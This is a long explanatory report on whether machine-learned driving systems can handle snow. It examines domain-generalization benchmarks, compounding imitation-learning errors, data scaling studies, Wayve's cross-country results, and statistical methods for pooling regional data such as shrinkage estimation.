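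The table shows average accuracy in per cent. CORAL makes the statistics of the network's internal features match across domains. The middle column is the realistic test, because the researchers chose each method's settings using only the training domains. For the last column, they chose the settings using data from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have for an unseen condition.

| Method | Settings chosen without test data | Settings chosen with test data |
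|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network, artificially varied the training images and tuned the settings carefully. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.2 per cent against 58.5 for ordinary training when the researchers chose settings using test data, but 51.8 against 52.0 when they chose settings without it. IRM could therefore remove the shortcut only when the researchers already had examples from the condition where the shortcut failed.

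*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that comparing methods only by their average accuracy can mislead, and that datasets with four or six domains are too small to compare methods on their worst domains. DomainBed is therefore weak evidence about whether group DRO protects the worst group, the purpose group DRO was designed for. It is better evidence that we shouldn't expect any of these methods to cope with a condition missing from the training data.

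The finding has mostly held up. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages over four of the DomainBed collections. Ordinary training scored 59.8 per cent, IRM 52.2, and SAGM, a stronger recent method, 61.9. Ordinary training with a different type of network also scored 61.9, so changing the network helped as much as switching to SAGM.

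The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) beat its rivals by 2 to 4 points on three datasets when most of the network stayed fixed. In one further test, which trained the whole network, the method scored 95.0 per cent, compared with 95.1 for ordinary training and 95.2 for IRM. A developer with enough computing power to train the whole network may therefore gain nothing from the method.

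Driving systems combine several sensors, so a benchmark with several types of input is more relevant. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations such as video with sound. They found that specialised methods gave only marginal gains overall and that none was best throughout. The clearest exception was diagnosing faults in motors under new operating conditions, where the best method scored 78.2 per cent and ordinary training 69.9. Models trained directly on the new conditions scored 99.9, so even here data from those conditions improved scores far more than the better method did. All the methods also did significantly worse when an input was corrupted or missing, as happens when slush covers a sensor.

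Very large pretrained models often do well on these benchmarks, but *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that much of this success came from test-like images in the training data. This overlap makes the benchmarks a poor test of unfamiliar conditions. A carmaker could use the same effect deliberately, by having its fleet record enough snow to make snow a familiar condition.

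### How small steering errors grow

All these limits treat decisions as separate, but a learned driver's steering errors can compound. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much damage this can do. Let ε be the average probability that the learned driver makes a wrong decision in situations that the human driver reaches, and let T be the number of decisions in a drive. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and every later decision is wrong too.

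The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most about ε, and that mistake can lead to at most T wrong decisions. Adding this up over T steps limits the expected number of wrong decisions to T × ε × T, or T²ε. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected number would be only Tε.

A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a one-minute drive. If its error rate is 1 in 10,000 and its mistakes are independent, it averages 0.06 mistakes per drive. If each mistake makes every later decision wrong too, the average is about 18. Doubling the drive to two minutes doubles the average for independent mistakes and roughly quadruples it when mistakes carry forward.

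Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the expert driving and train a controller to imitate it.
2. Let the learned controller drive.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each situation that the controller reached.
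4. Add these situations and corrections to the training data, and train again on everything.
5. Repeat from the second step.

The training data then include the controller's own mistakes and examples of how to recover from them. The limit becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learned controller reaches, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the limit grows only in proportion to T. The advantage disappears if a single mistake can ruin the whole drive, because u can then be as large as T.

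Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A simple controller steered from small images of the game. Training it on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

The value of u is probably higher on snow. A driver can correct a slight drift almost at once on dry asphalt, but on an icy descent even an expert may be unable to stop the car after one late decision. Collecting corrections there would therefore be less effective and more dangerous.

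### Are recordings alone enough?

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the standard way of training can avoid the quadratic growth in T²ε, which for more than a decade had seemed a strong reason to collect corrections. In standard training, the model gives a probability to each possible action, and is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action.

The proof considers whole drives instead of single decisions. The learned controller and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same on the expert's drives as on the controller's. Training with this penalty makes that probability at most proportional to ln(|H|/δ)/n, with no extra factor for the length of the drive. One disagreement can add at most T to the total error, so the total error grows at most in proportion to T.

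The result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, that the list of candidates includes a perfect copy of the expert, and that the model uses the same weights throughout the drive. Human drivers vary, and the number of recorded drives needed can still grow with T² for variable experts. Foster and colleagues also accept that corrections probably help in practice, for reasons their assumptions leave out.

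Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out a more serious difficulty for cars in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. The earlier results require the model to match the expert's action exactly, which is possible when choosing a word or a chess move. But steering is continuous, so a model can have a tiny average steering error and still be slightly wrong every time. If it returns 0.0199 when the human driver steers at 0.0200, that counts as an error.

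Simchowitz and colleagues proved that such errors can grow exponentially, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. Their result covers controllers that respond smoothly to the current situation and use no memory or elaborate randomness. In their worst-case example, the error grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T, where T is the number of decisions, until it reaches a ceiling. This is a factor of about 130 over 100 decisions.

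The cause is uncertainty about how the vehicle responds. In a simple model, let x be the car's drift from its path and u the correction. The next drift is 1.1x + u in one possible world and −1.1x + u in the other. A correction of −1.1x removes the drift completely in the first world but more than doubles its size at each step in the second. An expert who never drifts produces identical recordings in both worlds, so the learner can't tell which correction is right. Real skids are somewhat similar, because a driver whose rear wheels slide outwards in a bend has to steer out of the bend.

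If disturbances don't die out on their own, exponential growth in errors can be unavoidable for every method that learns only from the expert's recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that knowing how the vehicle responds can prevent this growth in other cases, as can recording an expert whose driving varies enough around the ideal path. Waymo could do both in its work on icy closed courses, by measuring the car's response and recording recoveries from slides.

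In the researchers' simulations, more elaborate controllers also did better, especially those that executed four or eight planned actions before taking a new observation. Controllers trained by ordinary imitation drove worse as their error on recorded data fell. This matches the results from real traffic data, where planners improved in open-loop tests but drove worse in closed-loop tests.

### What would have to be true of snow?

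A guarantee for snow needs at least one assumption that connects the recordings to the next storm. The table lists the main candidates.

| Assumption | What would follow | Can a developer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Future snow resembles recorded snow | The standard limit, counting separate storms as examples | Partly, by holding back whole storms or winters |
| The right action depends only on the recorded inputs | Reweighted data could suit a snowier place, if they already include snow | Only with the right actions from snow |
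| Snowy inputs resemble dry ones, and one controller suits both | The limit with d and λ | The first part, from images; the second, only with the right actions from snow |
| New snow is a mixture of known groups | The worst-group error covers it | Partly, by looking for recordings that fit no group |
| An expert can recover from any single mistake | With DAgger, errors grow in proportion to time | Yes, for the surfaces and speeds tried on a closed course |

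The assumption about recovery is the easiest to test because engineers can check it physically, by making a car slide on a frozen track and seeing whether a skilled driver regains control. But passing this test doesn't guarantee that the controller will recognise the ice.

The first assumption is the most useful, but it requires data from many storms. If a developer chooses one controller before testing it in 50 independent storms and calculates its failure rate in each, the margin is still 17 percentage points with |H| = 1 and δ = 0.05. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests making such assumptions more realistic by collecting data that represent how conditions tend to change. For a fleet, that would mean sampling different winters, regions and kinds of snow. Tests on past storms cannot establish that next winter will resemble them, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rightly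 call assumptions of this kind "untestable".

Learned driving networks often do much better than these limits suggest. NVIDIA's network drove on public roads although the standard formula gives no useful limit for it, and four of the models in *Fail2Drive* coped fairly well with unfamiliar objects that only required braking. The theorems cover the worst case and leave out regularities in real roads and trained networks. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) derived a limit for unseen settings based on how flexibly a model can fit random patterns. They argue that ordinary training works well when the developer restrains that flexibility.

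The reply shows that theory doesn't prove learned cars must fail in snow, but it doesn't provide the missing guarantee. The same four models did much worse when the right response was new, and their developers couldn't have used these formulas to predict either result.

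## Does more pooled driving data help?

Researchers can't predict from theory how much another thousand hours of recordings will improve a car's driving, so they have measured it. They train the same kind of model on larger and larger datasets and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. The simplest is a power law, error = a × n^(−b), where n is the amount of data and a and b are constants. Each doubling of the data then cuts the error by the same percentage, which is 19 per cent when b = 0.3.

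### Smaller errors on recorded drives

Naumann and colleagues trained their model on ten datasets, ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. Each dataset contained the previous one and was twice its size. In the open-loop test, they measured the distance between the model's planned position three seconds ahead and the position the human driver actually reached.

The last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 hours, reduced this error by 2.6 per cent, from 0.936 metres to 0.912. Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing it by a further 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent would take 29,000 and 5 per cent would take 273,000. The estimates rise so steeply because their fitted curve levels off. By that curve, even unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the error by less than 7 per cent. They also tended to underestimate how much data was needed. Using the smaller datasets,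 they predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error level that actually took 8,192.

The floor depends partly on the model. A larger network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so a developer who keeps adding data to a small network gets little benefit from most of it.

Lane keeping makes up 91.8 per cent of the recorded examples, turns 5.2 per cent and lane changes 3 per cent, so the overall average error mostly reflects lane keeping. With the full dataset, the error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.73 for turns and 1.54 for lane changes. Turns are also harder to plan, so their rarity isn't the only cause of their higher error.

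Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), some of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, used a larger dataset of about 4 million short recordings, or 30,000 hours, in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their model uses seven cameras and lidar to plan six seconds ahead. Its average path error fell as a power law with b = 0.188, so each doubling of the data reduced the error by 12 per cent. At that rate, halving the error takes 40 times as much data. Their curve has no floor below which the error stops falling, but they fitted it to only five models, which is too few to rule one out.

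The largest study, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models to predict how the car and nearby road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Prediction error fell steadily as training used more computing power, although this curve also began to flatten.

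Baniodeh and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times as much computing for training should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were roughly 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing, which leaves more computing for processing data. The researchers suspect that driving models need so many examples because most recordings show ordinary situations, such as driving straight ahead.

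### Does the car drive better?

In closed-loop tests, more data helped much less consistently. Naumann and colleagues put their models on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic and measured how far each drove before leaving the road. The distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre through a further 32-fold increase in data. Altering the training images to resemble the simulator's didn't help, and neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

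Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 real scenes in three dimensions, so the camera views changed as the model drove through them. Scores for efficiency and route following rose steadily with more data. Compliance with traffic rules improved unevenly. Safety and comfort rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings. The researchers suggest that further gains in safety may depend more on the mix of recordings than on their number.

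At Waymo, by contrast, closed-loop failures kept falling as the models grew. Baniodeh and colleagues ran each model through 30-second simulated scenes and counted a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. They credit the result partly to comparing different sizes of one simple design, whereas many earlier studies compared designs that differed in several ways.

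Part of the difference may come from the inputs. Waymo's models received the positions and speeds of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. They never had to interpret a simulated camera image or find a car in fog. The study is therefore good evidence that planning improves with scale, but it doesn't cover perception, the step that fog impairs most. Data, model size and computing also increased together, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone.

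Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied how a model changes internally as its training data grow. They used up to 80,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset, or about 200 hours. Their imitation model's closed-loop results levelled off after roughly 20,000 scenes. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. If a probe succeeds, that activity contains the information in a usable form.

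The probes showed that with more data, the model increasingly ignored distant vehicles that didn't matter, but it didn't reliably pick out which nearby vehicles were dangerous. Before collisions, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second, when the car had little chance of avoiding the crash. Practice in a simulator helped more here than extra recordings. A second model, trained there by trial and error (reinforcement learning), crashed much less often with at most 10,000 scenes, although its few crashes showed a similar late signal.

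| Study | Largest training set | Closed-loop result | Results reported separately for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | No gain after 256 hours | Lane keeping, lane changes, turns |
| Zheng and colleagues | About 30,000 hours | Safety gains slowed after 200,000 recordings | Types of road and manoeuvre |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Failures kept falling | Types of road user |
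| Jeon and colleagues | About 200 hours | Imitation levelled off near 20,000 scenes | Types of manoeuvre |

None of the four studies reports a separate curve for any kind of weather or region. Naumann and colleagues were best placed to do so, because they knew which recordings came from snow or ice. But they set aside only about 2 per cent of their data, or roughly 170 hours, for testing. If 5 per cent of that was on snow or ice, they had less than nine hours of those conditions to test on.

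Jeon and colleagues did test one rare condition unrelated to weather, an empty road. Most scenes in their dataset contain several vehicles. When they removed all the other vehicles, which should make driving easier, the models left the road more often and made less progress. More training data reduced this drop in performance but didn't eliminate it.

### Which recordings are worth adding?

Zheng and colleagues sorted their recordings into 23 types of scenario and picked two in which the model did badly. Judging by the labels, one involved changing lanes near a side road and the other involved joining a main highway from a side road. They then increased the number of recordings of each of these two types while keeping the whole training set at 2 million.

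| Scenario | Original set | Smaller increase | Larger increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change near a side road | 4,972 recordings, error 0.788 | 7,218 recordings, error 0.711 | 21,836 recordings, error 0.529 |
| Joining a main highway | 643 recordings, error 0.786 | 1,485 recordings, error 0.653 | 2,569 recordings, error 0.593 |

For the lane change, about 17,000 extra recordings, less than 1 per cent of the training set, cut the error by a third. Under the study's general power law, the same percentage improvement would take about 15 million more recordings of ordinary driving. This comparison is rough because the power law describes the average over all scenarios, and the researchers didn't test how much random additions would have helped these two scenarios. The new recordings also replaced others, and the published results don't include the scenarios that lost recordings. Still, the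 difference is so large that targeted collection very likely needs less data to fix a known weakness.

Snow is a known weakness of learned driving systems, and there are few recordings of it. Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's product work on weather, told The Verge that snow often makes up less than 5 per cent of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of 1 per cent (Hawkins, 2025, *Is Waymo ready for winter?*).

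When little of a fleet's driving is in snow, reducing the error in snow can take many more hours of ordinary driving. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 hours, of which 1 per cent, or 100 hours, is in snow. Suppose also that the error in snow falls as a power law in the number of snowy hours, with b = 0.3, and that driving in other weather doesn't reduce it. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as many snowy hours, so the developer needs about 900 more. It can get them by sending cars out in snow for 900 hours, or by waiting for the fleet to record another 90,000 hours with the same share of snow.

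The value of 0.3 is only an example. The two targeted scenarios in Zheng and colleagues' study imply values of about 0.27 and 0.20, and lower values make the task much harder.

| b | Data needed to halve the error | Extra hours in snow | Extra ordinary hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 times | 900 | 90,000 |
| 0.27 | 13 times | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| 0.20 | 32 times | 3,100 | 310,000 |
| 0.188 | 40 times | 3,900 | 390,000 |

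If the error in snow levels off above zero as data increases, as the overall error does in Naumann and colleagues' curve, even unlimited data may not halve it. The hours of snow driving also need to come from many different storms.

In this example, an hour in snow is worth 100 ordinary hours, whatever the value of b, because snow makes up one hour in 100. Targeted collection is cheaper unless it costs more than 100 times as much per hour. A robotaxi company pays specialists to sit in its test cars, and an hour in Michigan probably costs it a little more than an hour in Phoenix. But a carmaker's customers do the driving. Ten thousand cars driven an hour a day would record 90,000 hours in nine days, though none of those hours would include snow if they were recorded in July.

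For a very large fleet, the hard part is finding the recordings that would correct the model's mistakes. If 1 per cent of the 200 million miles that Tesla says its fleet covers each day were in snow, that would be 2 million snowy miles a day, far more than anyone could label by hand. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Hawkins that machine learning can have trouble with a partly covered stop sign if the training data contained none. But the strongest models in *Fail2Drive* mostly coped with such signs and did much worse when the whole road was blocked. A developer who collected snowy stop signs because they seemed difficult might therefore not correct the model's worst mistakes. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing scenarios in which their model had already performed poorly.

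In Waymo's study, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, and the models could also predict the movements of the Waymo car. Ten miles of observing others helped about as much as 2 to 3 miles of a safety driver's own driving. This suggests that a test car in Detroit could learn both from its safety driver and from the local drivers around it. Observing others might help less in snow, where other cars are harder to track. All the observations also came from Waymo's own vehicles, so the result doesn't establish how useful recordings from another company's cars would be.

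### How much carries over from other conditions?

The worked example assumes that only hours driven in snow improve driving in snow, which is probably too pessimistic. A model that has learned to give way to pedestrians on dry roads doesn't have to learn it again in winter. Suppose an hour in other weather were worth one-hundredth of an hour in snow. Halving the error would still take 90,000 ordinary hours, but it would now take about 1,800 hours in snow, because the developer would start with more useful data. Targeted collection would therefore still be 50 times as efficient.

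Zheng and colleagues found that training in some scenarios can help a model plan in others. They removed all examples of two scenarios from the training data: steering round an obstacle at high speed on a highway, and queuing to turn at a junction. The training set still contained elements of both, such as fast driving and steering round obstacles at low speed. With 50,000 recordings, the model planned much worse in the missing scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the difference disappeared, and its error on the highway task was even lower than in some familiar scenarios.

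This is encouraging for a fleet that has recorded plenty of snow and hills but few snowy hills. However, the test was open-loop, and the missing scenarios didn't change how the car responded to its controls. A model could plan a sensible path down a snowy hill and still brake too late.

### Wayve's results in new countries

The British developer Wayve has published the most direct claims that driving data from one country help in another. James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that with 500 hours of US driving collected over eight weeks, Wayve's system learned to turn right on red and merge onto freeways, and approached its British performance. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, the model did poorly before it had any US data, then improved fivefold after 100 hours and 40-fold with a further 400.

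Wayve also found that training on British, American and German data together improved driving in all three countries more than training on local data alone. The published summary doesn't give the number of hours in each mix, so the pooled model may have done better because it had more data in total. If so, the comparison doesn't show how much an hour of British data improves driving in Germany. Either way, pooling would be worthwhile for a developer with few local recordings.

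Wayve says its performance in Japan doubled within a month with only 1 per cent local data. Two months later it had a single model for all its markets, with Japanese driving making up 2 per cent of the training data. EVMagz lists the gains after this work as 275 per cent in Japan, 210 in the United States, 190 in Germany and 150 in Britain. If all four figures describe the same model, adding data from other countries did not reduce performance in any of the four. One per cent can also be a lot of driving, since in a pool of 50,000 hours it would be 500 hours, as much as Wayve collected in America.

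These multiples are hard to interpret because Wayve doesn't define what it measured. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) describes the measure as the company's internal metric. If it were the distance between safety-driver interventions, a 40-fold gain could mean going from half a mile to 20 miles, which would be rapid learning but still far from driverless operation. Without the starting point, an outsider can't tell whether a large gain produced a good system or only improved a very bad one.

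Wayve then tested a single model on a tour of cities. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90, which the company visited in 90 days without retraining the model for any of them. The model drove for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision, half of them in dense urban areas. Wayve had no data from 14 per cent of the cities, and only sparse data from carmakers or other partners for another 47 per cent.

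The tour later passed 500 cities, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor. The pension plan calls these drives zero-shot, meaning that Wayve didn't fine-tune the model for each city. Only about 13 of the first 90 cities would qualify under the stricter definition used so far, which allows no local training data. Those 13 are still a harder test of driving in an unfamiliar city than most academic experiments, because the car drove on real roads. But Wayve's post doesn't include a count of interventions, so it shows that the model could drive in these places under supervision, but not how well.

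Wayve has published even less about winter. Its account of the tour mentions storm-soaked highways in Montana and hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps, but gives no result for snow. Driving Vision News (2026) reported that an outside reviewer rode in a Wayve car near Leonberg, in southern Germany, on a morning just below freezing. There was ice on the ground but no rain or fog, so this single ride is little evidence of how the car would handle a snowstorm.

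A dataset can cover many places but include little data from each. NVIDIA offers developers a driving dataset of 1,727 hours from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. That averages 69 hours per country and about 40 minutes per city, so for many cities it may include few or no recordings of their worst weather.

### Can data from elsewhere make a car worse?

Waymo told Fish that data from snowier cities would help its entire fleet handle harsher conditions. Waymo (2023) had already compared its software updates, including those for heavier fog and rain, to a driving lesson for one car that teaches the whole fleet. The comparison holds in that Waymo can install the same update on every car, and its cars exchange warnings about slippery streets. But sharing software doesn't show that training on a storm in Minneapolis makes the cars drive better in Denver.

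Adding a new source of data can make a model worse, a problem sometimes called the data addition dilemma. The new data may conflict with the old, as when drivers in two countries respond differently to the same red light. It may also dilute rare conditions. If a developer adds 10,000 snow-free hours from Phoenix to a pool of 10,000 hours with 1 per cent snow, the pool still contains 100 hours of snow, but the share falls to 0.5 per cent. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so mistakes in snow now count half as much. A network too small to do well everywhere may then get better on dry roads and worse in snow. The developer can compensate by giving snowy recordings more weight, but the model may then memorise those few storms.

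Two experiments described earlier provide limited evidence of such harm in driving. In one, a detector did worse in dense fog after training on a mixture of fogs. In the other, a planner drove worse in a new city after fine-tuning on three other cities. However, the fog experiment didn't test a whole driving system, and the planner may have got worse because of how it learned by imitation rather than because data from different cities conflicted.

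Wayve, by contrast, reported gains in every country for which it gave results. Both sets of results may be right, since Wayve was adding data to a large model that was still improving quickly, while the academic models were small. Wayve also had an incentive to publicise its successes, and its average for a country could hide worse performance in snow there.

Waymo could test its claim by training one version of its software with the Minneapolis recordings and another without them, then comparing the two on recorded or simulated Denver storms. It would also need to run both versions on dry roads in Phoenix to check that adding the Minneapolis recordings hadn't made the software drive worse there.

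## When does pooling beat local data alone?

Snow recordings from Minneapolis are more likely to improve driving in Denver when Denver's own cars have recorded little snow and the two cities' winters are similar. Pooling adds many recordings to the few local ones, but some of them reflect conditions that differ from Denver's. This trade-off is easiest to work out for a single number, such as the average distance cars need to stop from 50 km/h on one region's snowy roads.

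### One region's braking distance

Suppose stopping distances in the region have a standard deviation, σ, of 10 metres. If a developer averages n independent local stops, unusually long and short ones partly cancel, and the expected squared error from random variation is σ²/n, called the variance. The average of a very large pool has almost no random error, but it differs from the region's true average by a systematic amount δ, called the bias, so its squared error is about δ².

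If δ is 3 metres, the pool's squared error is 9. The local average's squared error is 25 with four local stops, so the pool is better, but it falls to 4 with 25 stops, so local data are better. The two errors are equal at about 11 stops.

The developer can also mix the two averages, giving the local one a weight of w and the pooled one 1 − w. The expected squared error is then w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²δ², which is smallest when w = δ²/(δ² + σ²/n).

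| Local stops | Error, local average | Error, pool | Error, best mix | Local weight in best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 9 | 6.6 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 9.1 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 4 | 9 | 2.8 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The best mix of pooled and local data beats either one alone in every row. If the region's true average is 53 metres, the pool's average is 50 and four local stops happen to average 58, the mix gives 52.1, which is closer to the true average than either.

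With the best weight, the error simplifies to σ²/(n + σ²/δ²). Even an unlimited pool is therefore worth only σ²/δ² extra local stops, or about 11 in this example. If the region differed from the pool by 1 metre, the pool would be worth 100 local stops, and if it differed by 10 metres, it would be worth only one. Enlarging the pool soon stops helping, because a pool of 100 stops has a squared error of 10 and a pool of a million still has one of 9. Finding recordings from more similar places therefore helps much more than finding more recordings.

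Many local stops can also amount to little data if they come from only a few storms. Suppose that storms differ from one another with a standard deviation of 8 metres and stops within one storm with a standard deviation of 6, for a total standard deviation of 10, as before. Twenty-five stops from a single storm then give a squared error of about 65, not 4. Spreading them over five storms reduces it to about 14, still worse than the pool's 9. A city that has recorded thousands of stops in one blizzard may therefore still do better with data from elsewhere.

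*Model-sharing Games* (2020) derives exact errors of this kind for averages and linear regression, and treats pooling as each participant's own choice. In the braking example, a region with four stops should use the pool's average, while a region with 25 should use its own.

### The difference is usually unknown

To choose the weight, the developer has to know δ. The obvious estimate is the gap between the local average and the pool's, but with four local stops this estimate has a standard error of 5 metres, which is larger than δ itself, at 3 metres. Reducing the standard error to 1 metre takes 100 local stops, and by then pooling would barely improve the local average. Pooling could help more in rarer conditions, but it is also harder to check that it does, because there are fewer local stops.

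A wrong guess about the difference between the region and the pool can make the mix less accurate than local data alone. If the developer sets the weight for a difference of 3 metres, but the region is much icier than the pool and the real difference is 15 metres, the mix has a squared error of 123, about five times that of the four local stops alone. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) recommends comparing methods by their bias threshold, the largest bias at which a method still beats the unbiased estimate alone. For the mix with a local weight of 0.26, the threshold is 6.6 metres. A higher local weight raises the threshold but reduces the gain when the pool is a good match.

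In principle, mixing the shared model with the local one nearly always helps. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues found in *Optimal Model Averaging* (2021) that when estimating an average, some positive weight on the shared model always reduces the expected squared error. A small weight reduces the variance in proportion to the weight, but adds squared bias in proportion to the weight's square. The best weight may be tiny, though. With four stops and a difference of 15 metres, it is 0.1, which reduces the expected squared error only from 25 to 22.5.

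### Learning the difference from many regions

Four stops are too few to show how much a single region differs from the pool, but data from 200 such regions can show how much regions typically differ. If the local averages vary more than chance would produce, the extra variation must come from real differences between regions. James–Stein estimation is based on this idea. It moves every local estimate towards the overall average, which is called shrinkage.

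Let x̄ be the average of N regional estimates, s² the variance of each and S the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The James–Stein estimate for region i is

x̄ + B(xᵢ − x̄), with B = 1 − (N − 3)s²/S.

When S is small, most of the spread is due to chance, so B is small and every region's estimate moves close to the overall average. Each region mostly keeps its own estimate when S is large.

James and Stein proved in 1961 that for normally distributed estimates this reduces the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The version above needs at least four regions. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* also gives a formula for the gain when the true values are also normally distributed. If the regions' true values have a standard deviation of 3 metres and each region has four stops, the average squared error is 9.4 with 20 regions and 6.9 with 200. A developer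 who knew the overall average and the spread exactly would get 6.6, so a large fleet can learn almost the ideal amount of pooling with little data from any one place.

*Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) proves a similar result for decisions such as routing vehicles and siting facilities. Pooling can help there even when the problems are unrelated, and it probably helps most when there are many problems with little data each.

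The guarantee covers the total error over all regions, so predictions for individual regions can get worse. In the standard example, shrinking 18 baseball players' batting averages from their first 90 attempts of the 1970 season roughly halved the total squared error in predicting their averages for the rest of the season. But in simulations based on the players' later averages, shrinkage did worse for four of them, the two best and the two worst. For one of the four, Roberto Clemente, all 1,000 simulated shrinkage estimates were below his later average of 0.346.

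An unusually icy town is in Clemente's position. If its cars need 80 metres to stop, the pool's average is 50 and the local weight is 0.26, then even a perfectly accurate local average shrinks to 58 metres. Squared error penalises an estimate that is 22 metres too short as much as one that is 22 metres too long, but only the short estimate can make a car brake too late and hit something.

One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate, for example to one standard error. The town's estimate would fall only to 75 metres. In the baseball simulations, this limit cut Clemente's typical error from 0.077 to 0.056, close to the 0.049 error of his unshrunk average, and kept most of shrinkage's benefit for the other players.

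A hierarchical model applies the same idea when regions have different amounts of data. It assumes that the regional averages come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution's centre and spread from all the data, and pulls the estimates for regions with few measurements more strongly toward the centre. A common teaching example uses household radon levels in Minnesota, measured on a logarithmic scale. Lac Qui Parle county has a local average of 2.60, the state average is 1.23 and the hierarchical estimate is 1.61 (Rocke, 2017, *Multilevel Models*). The estimate is much nearer the state average because the county had only two measurements (University of Toronto, *hierarchical models*).

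Highway engineers use this method to estimate crash rates, shrinking the estimate for each stretch of road towards the average for roads of its type. The choice of comparison group matters as much as the calculation. A baseball fan would have compared Clemente with other leading hitters, and an icy town should likewise be compared with other icy towns. If temperature and gradient explain most of the differences between regions, the model can shrink each region's estimate towards the average for regions with similar temperatures and gradients, which leaves a much smaller δ.

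### One shared model or many local ones?

A controller has far more adjustable numbers than an average does, but a similar trade-off applies to some kinds of model. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares two simple strategies for m clients, which could be cars or cities, with N examples in total. One fits a single shared model to all the data, and the other trains a separate model for each client on its own data. In federated learning the data stay with the clients, but the analysis assumes that training the shared model reaches the best fit to all the data, so it also applies to a fleet that uploads its recordings.

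Each client has its own best possible model, and R² is the average squared distance between these models and their mean, weighted by how much data each client has. The excess risk is how much worse a trained model performs for a client than that client's best model would. Leaving out constant factors, Chen and colleagues proved these limits:

- The shared model's excess risk is at most about 1/N + R².
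- The local models' excess risk is at most about m/N.
- In the worst case, no method can do better than the smaller of the two.

When every client has the same amount of data, m/N is one divided by the number of examples per client. It corresponds to σ²/n in the braking example, and R² corresponds to δ². The shared model is therefore optimal when R² is below roughly m/N, and local training is optimal above that threshold. Chen and colleagues called this a "theorem of the alternative" because at least one of the two strategies must be optimal.

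"Optimal" here means rate-optimal. In the worst case, no other method's error shrinks faster as data accumulate, but another method's error may still be lower by a constant factor. In the braking example that factor is at most two. With four stops, the better of the two simple estimates has a squared error of 9, compared with 6.6 for the best mix. With 25 stops, the errors are 4 and 2.8. A carmaker should take such differences into account, although theorists ignore them. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the two strategies are enough in practice.

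*Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning*, the version published in 2023, uses the more modest term "approximate alternative". It also proves that training a shared model and then fine-tuning it locally is rate-optimal under some extra conditions.

The theorem requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function with a single lowest point. Its proof that no other method can do better also requires clients to have similar amounts of data. Fleets don't meet that condition, since a robotaxi company may have millions of miles from San Francisco but only a few weeks of tests from Fairbanks.

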